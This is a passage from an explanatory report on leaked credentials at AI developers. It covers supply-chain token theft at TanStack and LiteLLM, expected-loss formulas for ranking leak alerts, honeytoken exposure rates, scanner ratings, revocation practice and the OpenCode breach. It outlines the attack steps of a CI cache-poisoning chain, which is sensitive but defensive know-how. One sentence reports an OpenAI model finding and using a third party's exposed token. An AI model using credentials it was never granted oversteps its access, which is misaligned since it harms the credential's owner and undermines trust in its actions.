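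Malware can also steal each new token as it arrives. Mini Shai-Hulud, the malware that reached two OpenAI employees' devices, installed a program that watched for GitHub tokens and sent them to the attackers, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that the program contacted GitHub every 60 seconds and shut itself down after 24 hours. If a machine received a new one-hour token every hour, malware running for a day could collect 24 tokens, which together would be as useful to a thief as one token that lasted all day. How long the thief has access would then depend on how soon someone removed the malware.

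The theft from TanStack, where that attack began, is the clearest counterexample. TanStack had moved to Trusted Publishing so that it would have no long-lived publishing token to steal, and every maintainer used a second factor, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attacker got around both protections in several steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code automatically.
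2. That code put malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time.
3. TanStack's real release job loaded the cache, and the malicious code read the job's identity token from the machine's memory.
4. The code exchanged the identity token for a publishing token and used it at once.

On 11 May 2026 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, a record of the flaw, confirms that the attacker released them through TanStack's legitimate link with npm. The malicious versions also carried valid certificates of origin, which show where a package was built but not whether its code is safe.

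According to The Hacker News (2026), TanStack said that nobody had stolen any npm tokens, but also that the attacker had used TanStack's own pipeline to steal a publishing token "at the exact moment it was created". Both statements can be true if the first refers to tokens that TanStack had stored. A scan for leaked strings could not have prevented this theft, because the token didn't exist until the attacker's code was ready to use it.

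Short-lived credentials did restrict the attacker at TanStack, who had to act within minutes and from inside a running job, but six minutes were enough. In the March attack on LiteLLM, by contrast, thieves took stored publishing tokens and could choose when to use them.

Long-lived credentials elsewhere can also undermine short-lived ones. After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. In October the attacker used long-lived GitHub tokens to change that system and make it publish the malicious version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes a similar attack on a smaller npm package in September 2026. Because the package used Trusted Publishing, an attacker who could change its code could also publish it.

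Developers that adopt short-lived tokens therefore still need to search for leaked strings, but they also have to watch the systems that issue the tokens. The security company CloudSEK, which investigated the September case, recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release job. The attacker made such a change 14 minutes before the job could publish. An automatic block could have stopped the release in that time, but a maintainer might not have read an email soon enough.

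## Scoring the risk of a leaked credential

Scans, monitoring and decoys can produce more alerts than a security team can handle in a day. GitGuardian's guide *Prioritize incidents* says that customers who monitor public sources may have hundreds or thousands of leaks to review. A team that handles 20 alerts a day needs four working weeks to clear 400. If it takes them in order of arrival, it may start with keys that no longer work and leave a token for private models active for weeks.

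The most useful score for ranking alerts is an estimate of the developer's expected loss if nobody acts. That loss can be zero for a key that looks alarming and very large for a token in a forgotten project.

### The inputs and the formula

| Input | How to obtain it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the credential works | Ask the issuer | P(works) |
| Its reach | List its permissions, or ask the issuer or owner | The loss |
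| How public the exposure is | Note where it leaked and who can read that place | λ, the rate of hostile use |
| How long the exposure has lasted | Check the date of the commit, page or infection | The chance that someone has already used it |
| Remaining life | Check the expiry date and the team's usual response time | W, the days until it stops working |
| Signs of use | Search the issuer's logs | P(used), which becomes 1 if a thief is already using it |
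| The owner's role | Check staff and account records | The loss, if nobody can list the permissions |

The team can combine these inputs as follows:

expected loss = P(works) × P(used) × loss

P(used) = 1 − e^(−λW)

P(works) is the chance that the credential still works, and P(used) is the chance that a thief uses it before it expires or somebody revokes it. The loss is what the thief could cost the developer by querying models, reading data, changing code or copying weights. λ (lambda) is the average number of hostile uses per day for credentials leaked in the same kind of place. The window W starts on the day of the alert here, although a thief's window starts at the theft.

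The term e^(−λW) is the chance that no attacker uses the credential in W days. If λ is 0.1 per day and W is 30, the average number of hostile uses is three. Some 30-day periods can have more and others none, so the chance of at least one is 95%.

P(works) is close to 1 if the issuer has just accepted the credential. If nobody can test it, the team can start from the results for similar ones, such as the 18% that worked among the possible OpenAI keys in Demir and colleagues' study. The share is much higher for credentials that someone has verified before. In the latest retest of GitGuardian's credentials from 2022, 64% still worked, and Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports 88% for 10,616 leaked Amazon keys that the company retested in August. The team should enter zero only if the issuer confirms that the key no longer works, since a test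 can fail for other reasons.

The team should set W to its real response time instead of the one in its policy. If somebody else has to revoke the key, W may be months. After Demir and colleagues warned website owners, the number of working keys fell by only 26% in two weeks.

When the team doesn't know a key's permissions, it can use the owner's role as a rough substitute. A key from an engineer who runs the training servers probably gives more access than a trainee's. If the team already knows exactly what the key opens, it shouldn't also raise the score for an important owner, because that would count the same fact twice. The team also has to check that the key belongs to the company. GitGuardian's *Investigate public incidents* warns that a leak by a company's developer may involve only a personal credential.

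### How quickly strangers use leaked keys

Researchers estimate λ by leaking keys on purpose and waiting. Bourke and Grzelak, in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, describe such a test at the software company Atlassian. They published decoy Amazon keys every half hour for about a week on two sites. On a site for sharing text, strangers tried 9% of the keys within the week they were active. If p is the share used in t days, then

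λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

so 9% in seven days gives a λ of about 0.013 per day. At that rate, a key left there for 30 days would have a 33% chance of hostile use.

On the other site, which hosted code, strangers tried 82% of the keys, each about 30 minutes after publication. The formula fits this result badly. At a constant rate, strangers who tried 82% of the keys in half an hour would have tried 97% within an hour, but nobody tried the remaining keys while they were active. Bourke and Grzelak suspect that new code took half an hour to appear in the site's search results, where automated programs found it. A key that has gone unused for a week on such a site may therefore be much safer than a new one, although somebody may have copied it to use later.

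Later tests gave conflicting results for several locations. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a test by Clutch Security, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the fastest access times in a test by Cybenari.

| Where the credential leaked | Clutch Security | Cybenari, fastest access |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI, the registry of Python packages | Within several hours | 119 seconds |
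| Pastebin, a text-sharing site | Within several hours | 50 minutes |
| Docker Hub | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| npm | Not used during the test | Under 60 seconds |

Leaking a key on GitHub is clearly dangerous, but a team could justify almost any value of λ for npm. The test results may differ because criminals changed their habits between tests, or by chance because the number of keys was small.

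The estimate also depends on what counts as hostile use. In June 2026 Codatus, which is developing a tool to monitor repository settings, put Amazon keys in 75 private repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. According to Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), outsiders first used a key after six minutes, and used the keys 139 times in all, including 38 times after the repository was private again. But 134 of the 139 uses only checked whether a key worked or whom it belonged to. The other five, which involved two repositories, explored the account behind the key. Counting only exploration would give a much lower λ than counting every use. That λ would probably be too low, because whoever collected the working keys could use or sell them later.

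λ also depends on whose credential it is. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* describes an experiment with decoy storage areas. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) found that intruders were most likely to scan and abuse those named after companies. A developer of well-known AI models should therefore assume a higher rate than tests with anonymous accounts suggest.

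A developer can use its own logs to set an upper limit on λ, the daily rate of hostile use. If complete records show no hostile use in A days of exposure, λ is below about 3/A with 95% confidence, assuming a constant rate. After 300 days without hostile use, that limit is 0.01 per day, and the chance of hostile use in the next 30 days is at most 26%. This calculation doesn't work if the logs are incomplete or go back only a month.

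### Four credentials compared

Suppose an AI developer receives four alerts on the same morning. All the inputs below are invented.

| Credential | P(works) | λ per day | W in days | P(used) | Loss if used | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer key with a $1,000 cap, in a public repository | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 97% | $1,000 | $970 |
| Model-hosting token in a deleted fork | 0.6 | 0.002 | 90 | 16% | $20 million | $1.98 million |
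| Employee session in an infostealer log | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 39% | $2 million | $236,000 |
| Revoked administrator key in a public repository | 0 | – | – | – | $10 million | $0 |

A thief will almost certainly use the customer key, but the cap keeps the loss small. The token ranks first even though few people will ever find it, because it gives access to private models and nobody would otherwise revoke it for 90 days. The administrator key ranks last because it no longer gives access to anything.

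The ranking depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If λ for the deleted fork were ten times lower, the token's expected loss would fall to about $214,000, slightly below that of the employee session. Both losses would still be more than 200 times that of the customer key. The team can therefore be confident that the customer key comes third, but it can't be sure which of the other two should come first.

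If the team can handle only one of them today, it should compare the expected loss from waiting one more day, P(works) × (1 − e^(−λ)) × loss. This is about $57,000 for the session and $24,000 for the token. The team should handle the session first, despite its lower total, because a thief is more likely to use it soon. It can leave the token until tomorrow, but not for 90 days.

### Why adding points misleads

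A simpler method gives each credential points for validity, privilege and exposure, then adds them up. If each factor is worth 0 to 10 points, an invalid key can score higher than a valid one.

| Credential | Validity | Privilege | Exposure | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead administrator key | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Working ordinary key | 10 | 5 | 4 | 19 | 200 |

The risk score should multiply its factors rather than add them, because a leaked credential causes a loss only if a thief finds it, it works, and it opens something of value. The product is zero if any factor is zero, whereas a sum could still give a key that doesn't work a high score because of its high privilege.

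Doubling the weight of validity would fix this example, giving the dead key 20 points and the working one 29. But a working administrator key that no outsider can read would then score 20 + 10 + 0 = 30 and rank above the exposed, working ordinary key. Adding points is safe only if they are logarithms of the underlying quantities, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

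A score of zero for a dead key covers only future use, so the team still has to check whether anyone misused the key while it worked. If the administrator key was public for ten days while it worked, and λ was 0.5, the chance that someone used it is 1 − e^(−5), or more than 99%. The team should therefore keep a separate list of dead keys that need investigation, ranked by the chance of past use and the harm that could still follow. For each key, the team can use two questions from GitLab's *Security Incident Response Guide*: what level of access the account had, and what actions it took.

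### The reach of leaked GitHub tokens

Multiplying scores of 0 to 10 still understates how widely credentials can differ in reach. The 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found on public websites gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, more than a third of the total, and at least one gave access to none, so the average of about 82 is a poor guide to the reach of any one token.

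A token's reach also depends on what it allows and what the repositories contain, not only on how many it opens. The tokens allowed changes to all 9,720 repositories and full administrative control of 7,942. Twenty let their holders publish software packages, and 13 let them administer entire organisations. One gave control of a company's payment services and the code that sets up all its servers, and access to even one such repository can be more dangerous than access to a thousand student exercises.

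Amazon keys also vary in how much access they give. When Truffle Security retested a set of them, about 9,300 still worked, and 768 of those (8%) belonged to companies and gave full control of an account. In Ayrey's scan of Hugging Face datasets, 3,343 Amazon keys passed an identity check, but only 907 could list the account's storage areas. If a developer gave every working Amazon key the same score, the few that matter most would be hard to pick out.

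Owners may misjudge what a credential can access. Demir and colleagues warned a developer of software for radio transmitters, which are used in drones and toys, about an exposed GitHub token. The developer replied that the token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access. A team should therefore check a credential's permissions with the issuer where possible and treat the owner's recollection as provisional.

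Safeguards can reduce the loss without removing it. Amazon restricts some keys it knows have leaked, but The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* says the restrictions still allow harmful actions. In Codatus's test, they took effect 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure, long after strangers first found the leak. Owners may not notice the resulting bill either, because only 9.5% of the keys in Truffle Security's study had a budget alert, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. A team should lower its loss estimate only for limits it has confirmed are in place.

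### RiskHarvester

In *RiskHarvester*, Basak, Pardeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that scores leaked database passwords by multiplying the value of the data by the ease of attack. They developed it because existing scanners often give every secret of the same type the same severity, whether the database holds medical records or test data.

The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds the password in the source code, along with the address of the database it opens.
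2. It looks for the names of the database's tables and columns, such as "patient" or "blood_type", and matches them to categories of sensitive data. The value is 100 for highly sensitive data, 40 for moderate, 5 for low and 1 if nothing matches.
3. It checks whether outsiders can reach the address. The ease of attack is 100 if the database accepts connections from the internet and 1 if it runs only on the programmer's own computer, with 8 and 40 for cases in between.
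4. It multiplies the two numbers, for a score between 1 and 10,000.

The researchers tested it on 1,791 passwords from 188 GitHub repositories, which they had labelled by hand. It found the names of databases, tables and columns with a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%. It was less accurate at deciding what the names meant, with a precision of 85%. For example, it mistook "credit_limit" for a credit card number, which would make an ordinary business table look highly sensitive.

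They also asked 500 developers to rank three leaked passwords that TruffleHog had rated "Critical", and 52 replied. At first, 41 chose the one that looked most like a real password, but most of them changed their minds when they learned that it opened only a database on the programmer's own computer. After seeing RiskHarvester's scores, 45 of the 52 (86%) ranked the passwords in the same order as the scores.

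This is good evidence that developers understand the scores and find them persuasive, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the survey presented them as measures of risk and then asked whether people would change their order. Nobody checked whether high-scoring passwords led to larger losses. The low response rate matters less, since even 500 replies would have measured only opinion.

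RiskHarvester doesn't test whether a password works, which is the larger gap. A password that its owner changed last year would still score 10,000 if it once opened a reachable database of medical records. A team could correct for this by multiplying the score by P(works), the probability that the password works. The formula also has no term for time or for how many strangers can read the code. The tool covers four kinds of database and analyses mainly Python code, so it can't yet score a Hugging Face token or a Claude key. Basak and colleagues suggest extending it to such keys by examining the requests in which a program uses them.

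### Scanner vendors' ratings

Vendors usually offer broad severity levels. GitGuardian defines five in *Prioritize incidents*, its guide to leaks in companies' own code. They range from Critical, for a leak that concerns a critical service, to Info, for one with limited impact on a minor service. New alerts start as Unknown. The customer can write rules that assign a level automatically, and the first matching rule applies. If a rule that rates secrets in test files as Low comes before one that rates working administrator keys as Critical, a working administrator key in a test file will be rated Low.

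GitGuardian also scores public leaks from 0 to 100. An older machine-learning model calculated the score from factors such as the type of secret, whether it worked and where it appeared, but not whether the leak belonged to the customer. In August 2026, GitGuardian (2026) announced that AI agents would set the score instead. The change is still in beta.

According to GitGuardian's *Agents analysis*, a leak that the agents judge unrelated to the company always scores zero, however dangerous the secret. This keeps strangers' keys away from the top of the list, but it also sends a company's own leak to the bottom if the agents misjudge it as unrelated. Leaks that the agents haven't analysed get a blank instead of a zero, so a team that sorts by score has to check those separately.

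The agents' score doesn't change as a leak gets older, unlike the machine-learning score, which GitGuardian recalculated regularly. A token that scored 90 in March may still score 90 in June, after its owner has revoked it. The analysis also comes some time after the alert, so customers can't use the score to decide whether to page someone at night about a public leak. GitGuardian says the new score is much more precise than the old one, but its documentation gives no error rate for either. A customer could manually check a random sample of the leaks that the agents classified as unrelated for mistakes.

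### What is hard to score

The theft of model weights is the hardest loss to estimate. A developer can't take back a stolen copy, and the cost depends on what the thief and anyone else who obtains it do over several years. For the token in the example, a $1 million loss would give an expected loss of about $99,000, and a $1 billion loss would give about $99 million. Nobody can choose between those figures with much confidence. Much of the harm might also fall on people outside the company, such as victims of attacks that use the stolen model, and a score based on the developer's own costs would omit that harm.

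An average can also understate the risk of a disastrous loss. A certain loss of $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but a company might survive losing $1 million and not $1 billion. For weight-access credentials, a simple rule works better than a score: the company revokes any working credential immediately and investigates afterwards.

λ is almost unknown for several of the places that matter most to an AI developer. Most of the tests used Amazon keys in public places, which are poor evidence about how fast someone uses a session cookie from a private sale or a token in a deleted fork. The team can calculate the score with a low and a high value of λ. If the alert stays near the top with both, the uncertainty doesn't affect what to do.

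A leaked key that seems minor may reveal a powerful one. In the experiment with decoy storage areas, intruders who downloaded login instructions followed them exactly in eight cases and tried to enter another server. Demir and colleagues found a large bank's Amazon key in a public file that also contained private keys and the addresses of internal services, so a score for the Amazon key alone would not have covered everything the file exposed.

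To include a chain, the team can add the loss from each further credential, multiplied by the chance that a thief finds and uses it. Suppose a key that gives read access to old project files would cause a loss of $5,000 by itself, but gives a thief a 5% chance of finding and using a token whose theft would cause a loss of $20 million. The team would then enter a loss of about $1 million for the key, or 200 times as much. The team can find some of these chains by scanning everything the leaked key gives access to, though it may miss passwords described in a document or a chat.

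### Ranking or revoking everything

A developer could avoid most of this work by immediately revoking every working credential it finds. Revocation needs no estimate of λ or of the loss, and a team that spends an hour refining a score may already be too late.

Basak and colleagues argue that teams have to rank secrets because they can't remove them all. This argument is stronger for removing secrets from code than for revoking them, because removal takes far more work. A programmer may need days to rewrite a program that contains a password, while an issuer can often disable a key in seconds.

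The main drawback of revoking everything immediately is that it interrupts service. The team can compare the cost of that interruption with the loss expected while it prepares a replacement. Suppose a replacement takes two days and revoking the credential immediately would cost $5,000 in lost service. The expected loss over two days is $632 for the capped customer key, so it makes sense to prepare the replacement first. For the token in the deleted fork, it is about $48,000, so the team should revoke the token now and accept the interruption.

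Immediate revocation is therefore a sensible default for credentials that the developer controls, with a delay only when an interruption would clearly be worse than the risk of waiting. Scores are most useful for the remaining alerts, which involve keys that another company has to revoke, keys that important services depend on, and keys that no longer work but whose logs someone still has to read.

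## From alert to revocation

On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian's scanner alerted an xAI employee that they had published a working key on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). xAI appeared to have trained some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla. On 30 April, 59 days after the alert, the key still worked.

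By then the security researcher Philippe Caturegli had posted about the leak on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian's staff had looked into it. GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team, which told them to file a report through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws. A few hours later the repository was gone from GitHub. xAI didn't answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions, so it isn't clear when the company revoked the key.

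A similar leak followed on 13 July, when Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a script containing an xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, one of them only four days old. Caturegli emailed him, and the repository soon disappeared. But the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) published its account the next day.

GitGuardian found the leaked keys in both cases. In the first, the alert reached one person, who may have missed or misunderstood it, and the people who could revoke the key heard nothing for 59 days. In the second, in July, the alert went to someone outside xAI, who could delete his own files but may have had no way to revoke the key. Alerts should therefore go to the issuer as well as to the person who leaked the credential.

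### What to do after an alert

A developer that receives an alert about one of its credentials has five things to do:

1. Find out who owns the credential and which programs use it.
2. Revoke it at the service that issued it.
3. Replace it wherever a program still needs one.
4. Search the usage records back to the first moment of exposure.
5. Look for other credentials that a thief could have reached with it.

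Finding the owner is easier if each program has its own key. Anthropic recommends separate keys for development, testing and live products, so that a customer can disable one without stopping the others. The alert shouldn't include the full key, because the address of the page where it was found and its first few characters are usually enough to identify it. Anthropic asks customers not to put keys in emails or support tickets, even when writing to Anthropic.

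Some companies automate revocation. GitGuardian's tool for Claude keys sends one request to look up the leaked key and another to deactivate it. The tool relies on an administrator's key, and a thief who stole that key could deactivate the company's other keys too.

Creating a replacement key takes a minute, so it makes sense to do that before revoking the leaked one if somebody is available. Installing the replacement in every program may take days, and a key that opens private models shouldn't stay active that long. After revoking the old key, the team should try it once to confirm that the issuer refuses it.

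When a login is stolen, the team also has to end its existing sessions. OpenAI warns that turning on a second factor doesn't do this, and tells customers to reset the password first. Logging out of all sessions can take up to 30 minutes to work fully, so the team should keep watching the account during that time.

The search of usage records has to go back to when the key first became readable, which may be long before the alert. For the first xAI key, that meant at least 59 days of records. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost about half of them and couldn't have ruled out misuse. Demir and colleagues warned the developer of radio-transmitter software about an exposed GitHub token. The developer revoked the token and then handled this step well by checking the history of code changes, which showed no sign of tampering.

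A thief may still learn secrets through a key that only allows queries. Caturegli pointed out that xAI's private models might reveal details of the company's internal work, because xAI had probably trained them on its own data. Investigators should read the thief's queries, if the company stored them, and look for passwords or internal addresses in the answers. If the thief could have obtained another credential, the team has to revoke that one too and search the records of its use.

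### Why removal isn't revocation

Deleting a page that exposes a key doesn't stop the server from accepting the key, so any other copy still works, including one that a build tool later republishes. Elez's repository was gone within a day, but his key still worked.

Even large organisations may remove leaked keys without revoking them. When Demir and colleagues told a major international bank that a public file contained its Amazon keys, the bank promptly removed them from the file, but the researchers don't report that it revoked them.

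### A trial of warnings by email

To test how owners respond to warnings, Demir and colleagues notified 2,435 recipients about the working keys they had found on public websites. Most recipients were the sites' owners, but 156 were suppliers of third-party code. Few recipients published a security contact, so the researchers also tried standard addresses, such as those beginning "security@" and "webmaster@". Each message named the service, the page and the first part of the key, and asked the owner to remove and revoke the key. The researchers sent a reminder a week later.

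Of the 9,746 emails, 58% bounced. The researchers had failed to reach 68 banks, health organisations and public bodies, so they searched for better addresses by hand and found 61. They eventually reached 71% of the sites. They then checked daily for two weeks whether the keys were still on the pages and whether they still worked, and checked again after almost six months.

| Days after the first email | Keys still on a page | Keys that still worked |
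|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 | 706 (−50%) | 865 (−26%) |
| 172 | 1,019 (−27%) | 660 (−44%) |

In two weeks, owners removed half of the exposed keys but revoked only a quarter of the working ones. After 172 days, 56% of the keys that worked at the start still worked. The two columns cover slightly different sets of keys, probably because three services blocked the researchers' tests, but the gap between removal and revocation is still clear.

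Responses varied by service. The number of exposed OpenAI keys fell by 71% in two weeks, the largest drop, but many of those sites had only removed their keys without revoking them. Owners revoked 55% of the Amazon keys and just one Telegram key. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, that some keys were no longer in use or gave little access, and that others were too disruptive to revoke because the site used them for several purposes. The last explanation fits their finding that the most popular sites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones, since a large site is more likely to use one key in many places.

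Only 70 recipients wrote back, and 39 of them hadn't known about the leak. About 14 had known, including one who admitted leaving the problem alone. A national energy company and a software supplier to a country's main banks never replied, but both revoked their keys.

The trial had no unwarned control group, so some of the decline might have happened without the emails. Demir and colleagues compare the decline with the removal rate in older copies of the pages, about 10% a month, or roughly 5% in two weeks. This baseline is probably too low, because it comes from keys that were still on the pages when the study began. Even so, ordinary removal would have to be about 77% a month to account for the whole decline, so the emails almost certainly caused most of it.

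There is no similar baseline for revocation, but the later months can serve as a rough one. Between day 14 and day 172, the number of working keys fell by about 5% a month, far more slowly than in the first two weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the emails' effect, because the owners who responded quickly had already done so by day 14. A better trial would have delayed the warning to a random half of the sites, but the researchers would then have knowingly left hundreds of working keys in public for longer.

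### Reports that nobody receives

Leading AI companies aren't much easier to reach than small websites. When Wiz reported the leaks it found in its survey of such companies, almost half of its reports failed to arrive or got no answer. Many of the companies had no official channel for security reports. Wiz recommends that AI companies set one up from the start.

Companies usually give their contact for security reports in a file called security.txt, at a standard address on their website. Somebody has to read the reports and have the authority to revoke a key, or know who does. Sending people who report leaks to a bounty programme, as xAI did, helps a company sort genuine reports from noise and keep a record, but it adds a step when a working key is already public. A developer could accept reports of leaked keys by email and do the paperwork after revoking the key.

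Finding a contact can depend on luck. In *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, Kenst (2026) recounts how OpenAI wrote to him because one of its models had found and used an exposed token. The token belonged to Mailinator, a company he did some work for, and Mailinator replaced it after he passed the message on.

### Programmes that send keys to their issuers

If a code host sends a leaked key straight to its issuer, nobody has to find the owner first. GitHub has run such a programme since 2018, and OpenAI joined in June 2021. GitHub (2021) said it would scan every public commit for OpenAI keys and forward them to OpenAI, which would disable them and notify their owners. The process took a few seconds. Not every issuer promises to revoke a key. In July 2026 GitHub began sending keys to Resend, which may revoke a key or only notify the customer's administrators, according to GitHub's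 *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI's current policy extends beyond GitHub. According to its help page, OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. This covers only the keys OpenAI detects, so its customers still need to do their own scanning. Demir and colleagues found 181 working OpenAI keys on the front pages of public websites in September 2025, so OpenAI had either missed them or not yet adopted the policy.

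Anthropic joined the programme in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024), but its documentation describes automatic deactivation only for keys that GitHub finds in public repositories. If a Claude key appears on a web page or in a dataset, the owner should delete it from the account page without waiting for Anthropic to deactivate it.

Google is replacing its older keys for the Gemini models with "authorization keys". According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, these work only with Gemini by default, and Google quickly blocks them if its systems detect a leak. All new keys from AI Studio are authorization keys, and Google set September 2026 as the date from which Gemini would reject the older type altogether. Google promises less in its documentation about warning owners. According to United Nations University, as of February 2026 Google hadn't confirmed any plan to notify everyone whose older keys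 had gained access to Gemini.

Hugging Face lets anyone who finds a leaked token have it revoked, which also covers leaks that no partner is scanning for, such as a token in a forum post.

### The case for and against automatic revocation

Strangers often try a leaked key within minutes, but owners are slow to respond. Most of the keys in Demir and colleagues' trial still worked two weeks after the emails to owners went out. An issuer that revokes a key within seconds can act before most thieves do, without waiting for an employee to read an alert.

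The main drawback is that a live product may stop without notice. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes accidentally exposing a Gemini key and then deleting it. Google had flagged the account, and the user could no longer create keys of the older type or start new cloud projects. This held up an app on the day testers were due to try it. The post gives only the user's side, but if it is accurate, the restrictions outlasted the leak and affected unrelated projects.

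Some owners also don't believe that their key leaked. In another thread, *API key is leaked*, a user whose key Google had blocked insisted that they had never shared it or uploaded it to GitHub. A key can leak from a finished web page or another company's server without its owner knowing, so this doesn't show that Google made a mistake. But the forum reply only told users how to make a new key. If Google had told the user where it found the old one, the user could have fixed the cause, which may otherwise expose the new key too.

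A few owners publish keys on purpose. One company told Demir and colleagues that its public Amazon key could only add records to a single data stream, and that running a server to hide the key would cost money without improving security much. Automatic revocation would have stopped its data collection. But when the researchers questioned owners who had called their keys safe, several did not know that the keys gave much broader access. An issuer could let customers register a key as public in advance, after showing them exactly what the key allows.

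Automatic revocation might also invite sabotage. A rival could copy a key from a company's website and report it when the company is busiest, or a former employee could report one they remember from work. The issuer can check reported keys against its records, so the saboteur would need a real one. If a hostile person has a working key, revoking it is the right response even at a bad time. Revocation does more harm when the whole business depends on one key, which the owner can avoid by giving each program its own.

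An issuer can also restrict a key instead of revoking it, as Google did when it blocked exposed map keys only from using Gemini. An AI developer could let a leaked key query only the model it normally uses, from its usual network and under a low spending limit, for a day or two while the owner installs a new one. Restricting the key limits the bill and avoids a sudden outage, but it doesn't suit keys that can read files or copy weights, because a single successful request may be enough to cause harm.

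The case for automatic revocation is much stronger for an AI developer's internal keys than for its customers' keys. The developer issues the internal keys itself, revoking them interrupts its own staff, and they may give access to models that nobody outside the company should see. If xAI had automatically disabled internal keys as soon as they appeared in public code, it could have ended a 59-day exposure on the first day.

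### The OpenCode breach

Revocation becomes harder when a third party loses keys from several issuers at once. On 17 October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a popular AI coding agent, confirmed that intruders had broken into its online Console the night before. The Console stores a team's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the intruders entered an old system that OpenCode was about to shut down.

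OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected and emailed them all. It didn't publish the number of accounts or keys. Its chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure is for OpenCode as a whole, so it can't be used to estimate how many keys the intruders might have taken.

Users soon reported charges they didn't recognise. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* lists charges of about $450 from OpenAI and Anthropic for one user, more than $700 from OpenAI for another, and $1,700 for a third. OpenCode attributed the breach to a large distillation attack (an attempt to train a model on another model's answers). Experts cited in UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* questioned this because nobody had shown that the thieves used the keys for distillation.

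OpenCode couldn't revoke the keys because it hadn't issued them, so it notified the providers. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits the thieves had used. The providers could act on many keys at once, without waiting for each owner to read an email.

Clubic points out that deleting a key from the Console didn't disable it at the provider, so owners still had to revoke it there. The security company Safeguard advised users to list every key that anyone on their team had ever stored in the Console, create replacements, revoke the old keys and then update every program that used them. Programs stop working between the last two steps, but this order makes sense for a key that a thief probably has. Safeguard also told users to check their bills from 16 October onwards, and earlier if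 possible. OpenCode hadn't disclosed how long the intruders had had access.

An intermediary has more control over the keys it issues itself, but it still depends on others for the rest. After a breach in May 2026, Composio (2026), which connects AI agents to other services, told customers to replace their Composio keys by 11 p.m. on 23 May or their live projects would stop working. A deadline gives customers time to prepare, but it also gives a thief time to use stolen keys. Composio could not revoke some of the keys to other services that users had stored with it, so it asked customers to have their users revoke those keys with each provider.

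The first sign of such a breach may come from a provider instead of the company that lost the keys. Intruders entered the web host Vercel through a stolen Context.ai token. In April 2026 a Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned them of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach. The security company Trend Micro notes that this rests on one customer's account, and the key may have leaked some other way. Still, a company alerted to a leak of a key it never published should ask which outside services hold a copy, and replace the other credentials it has stored with those services.
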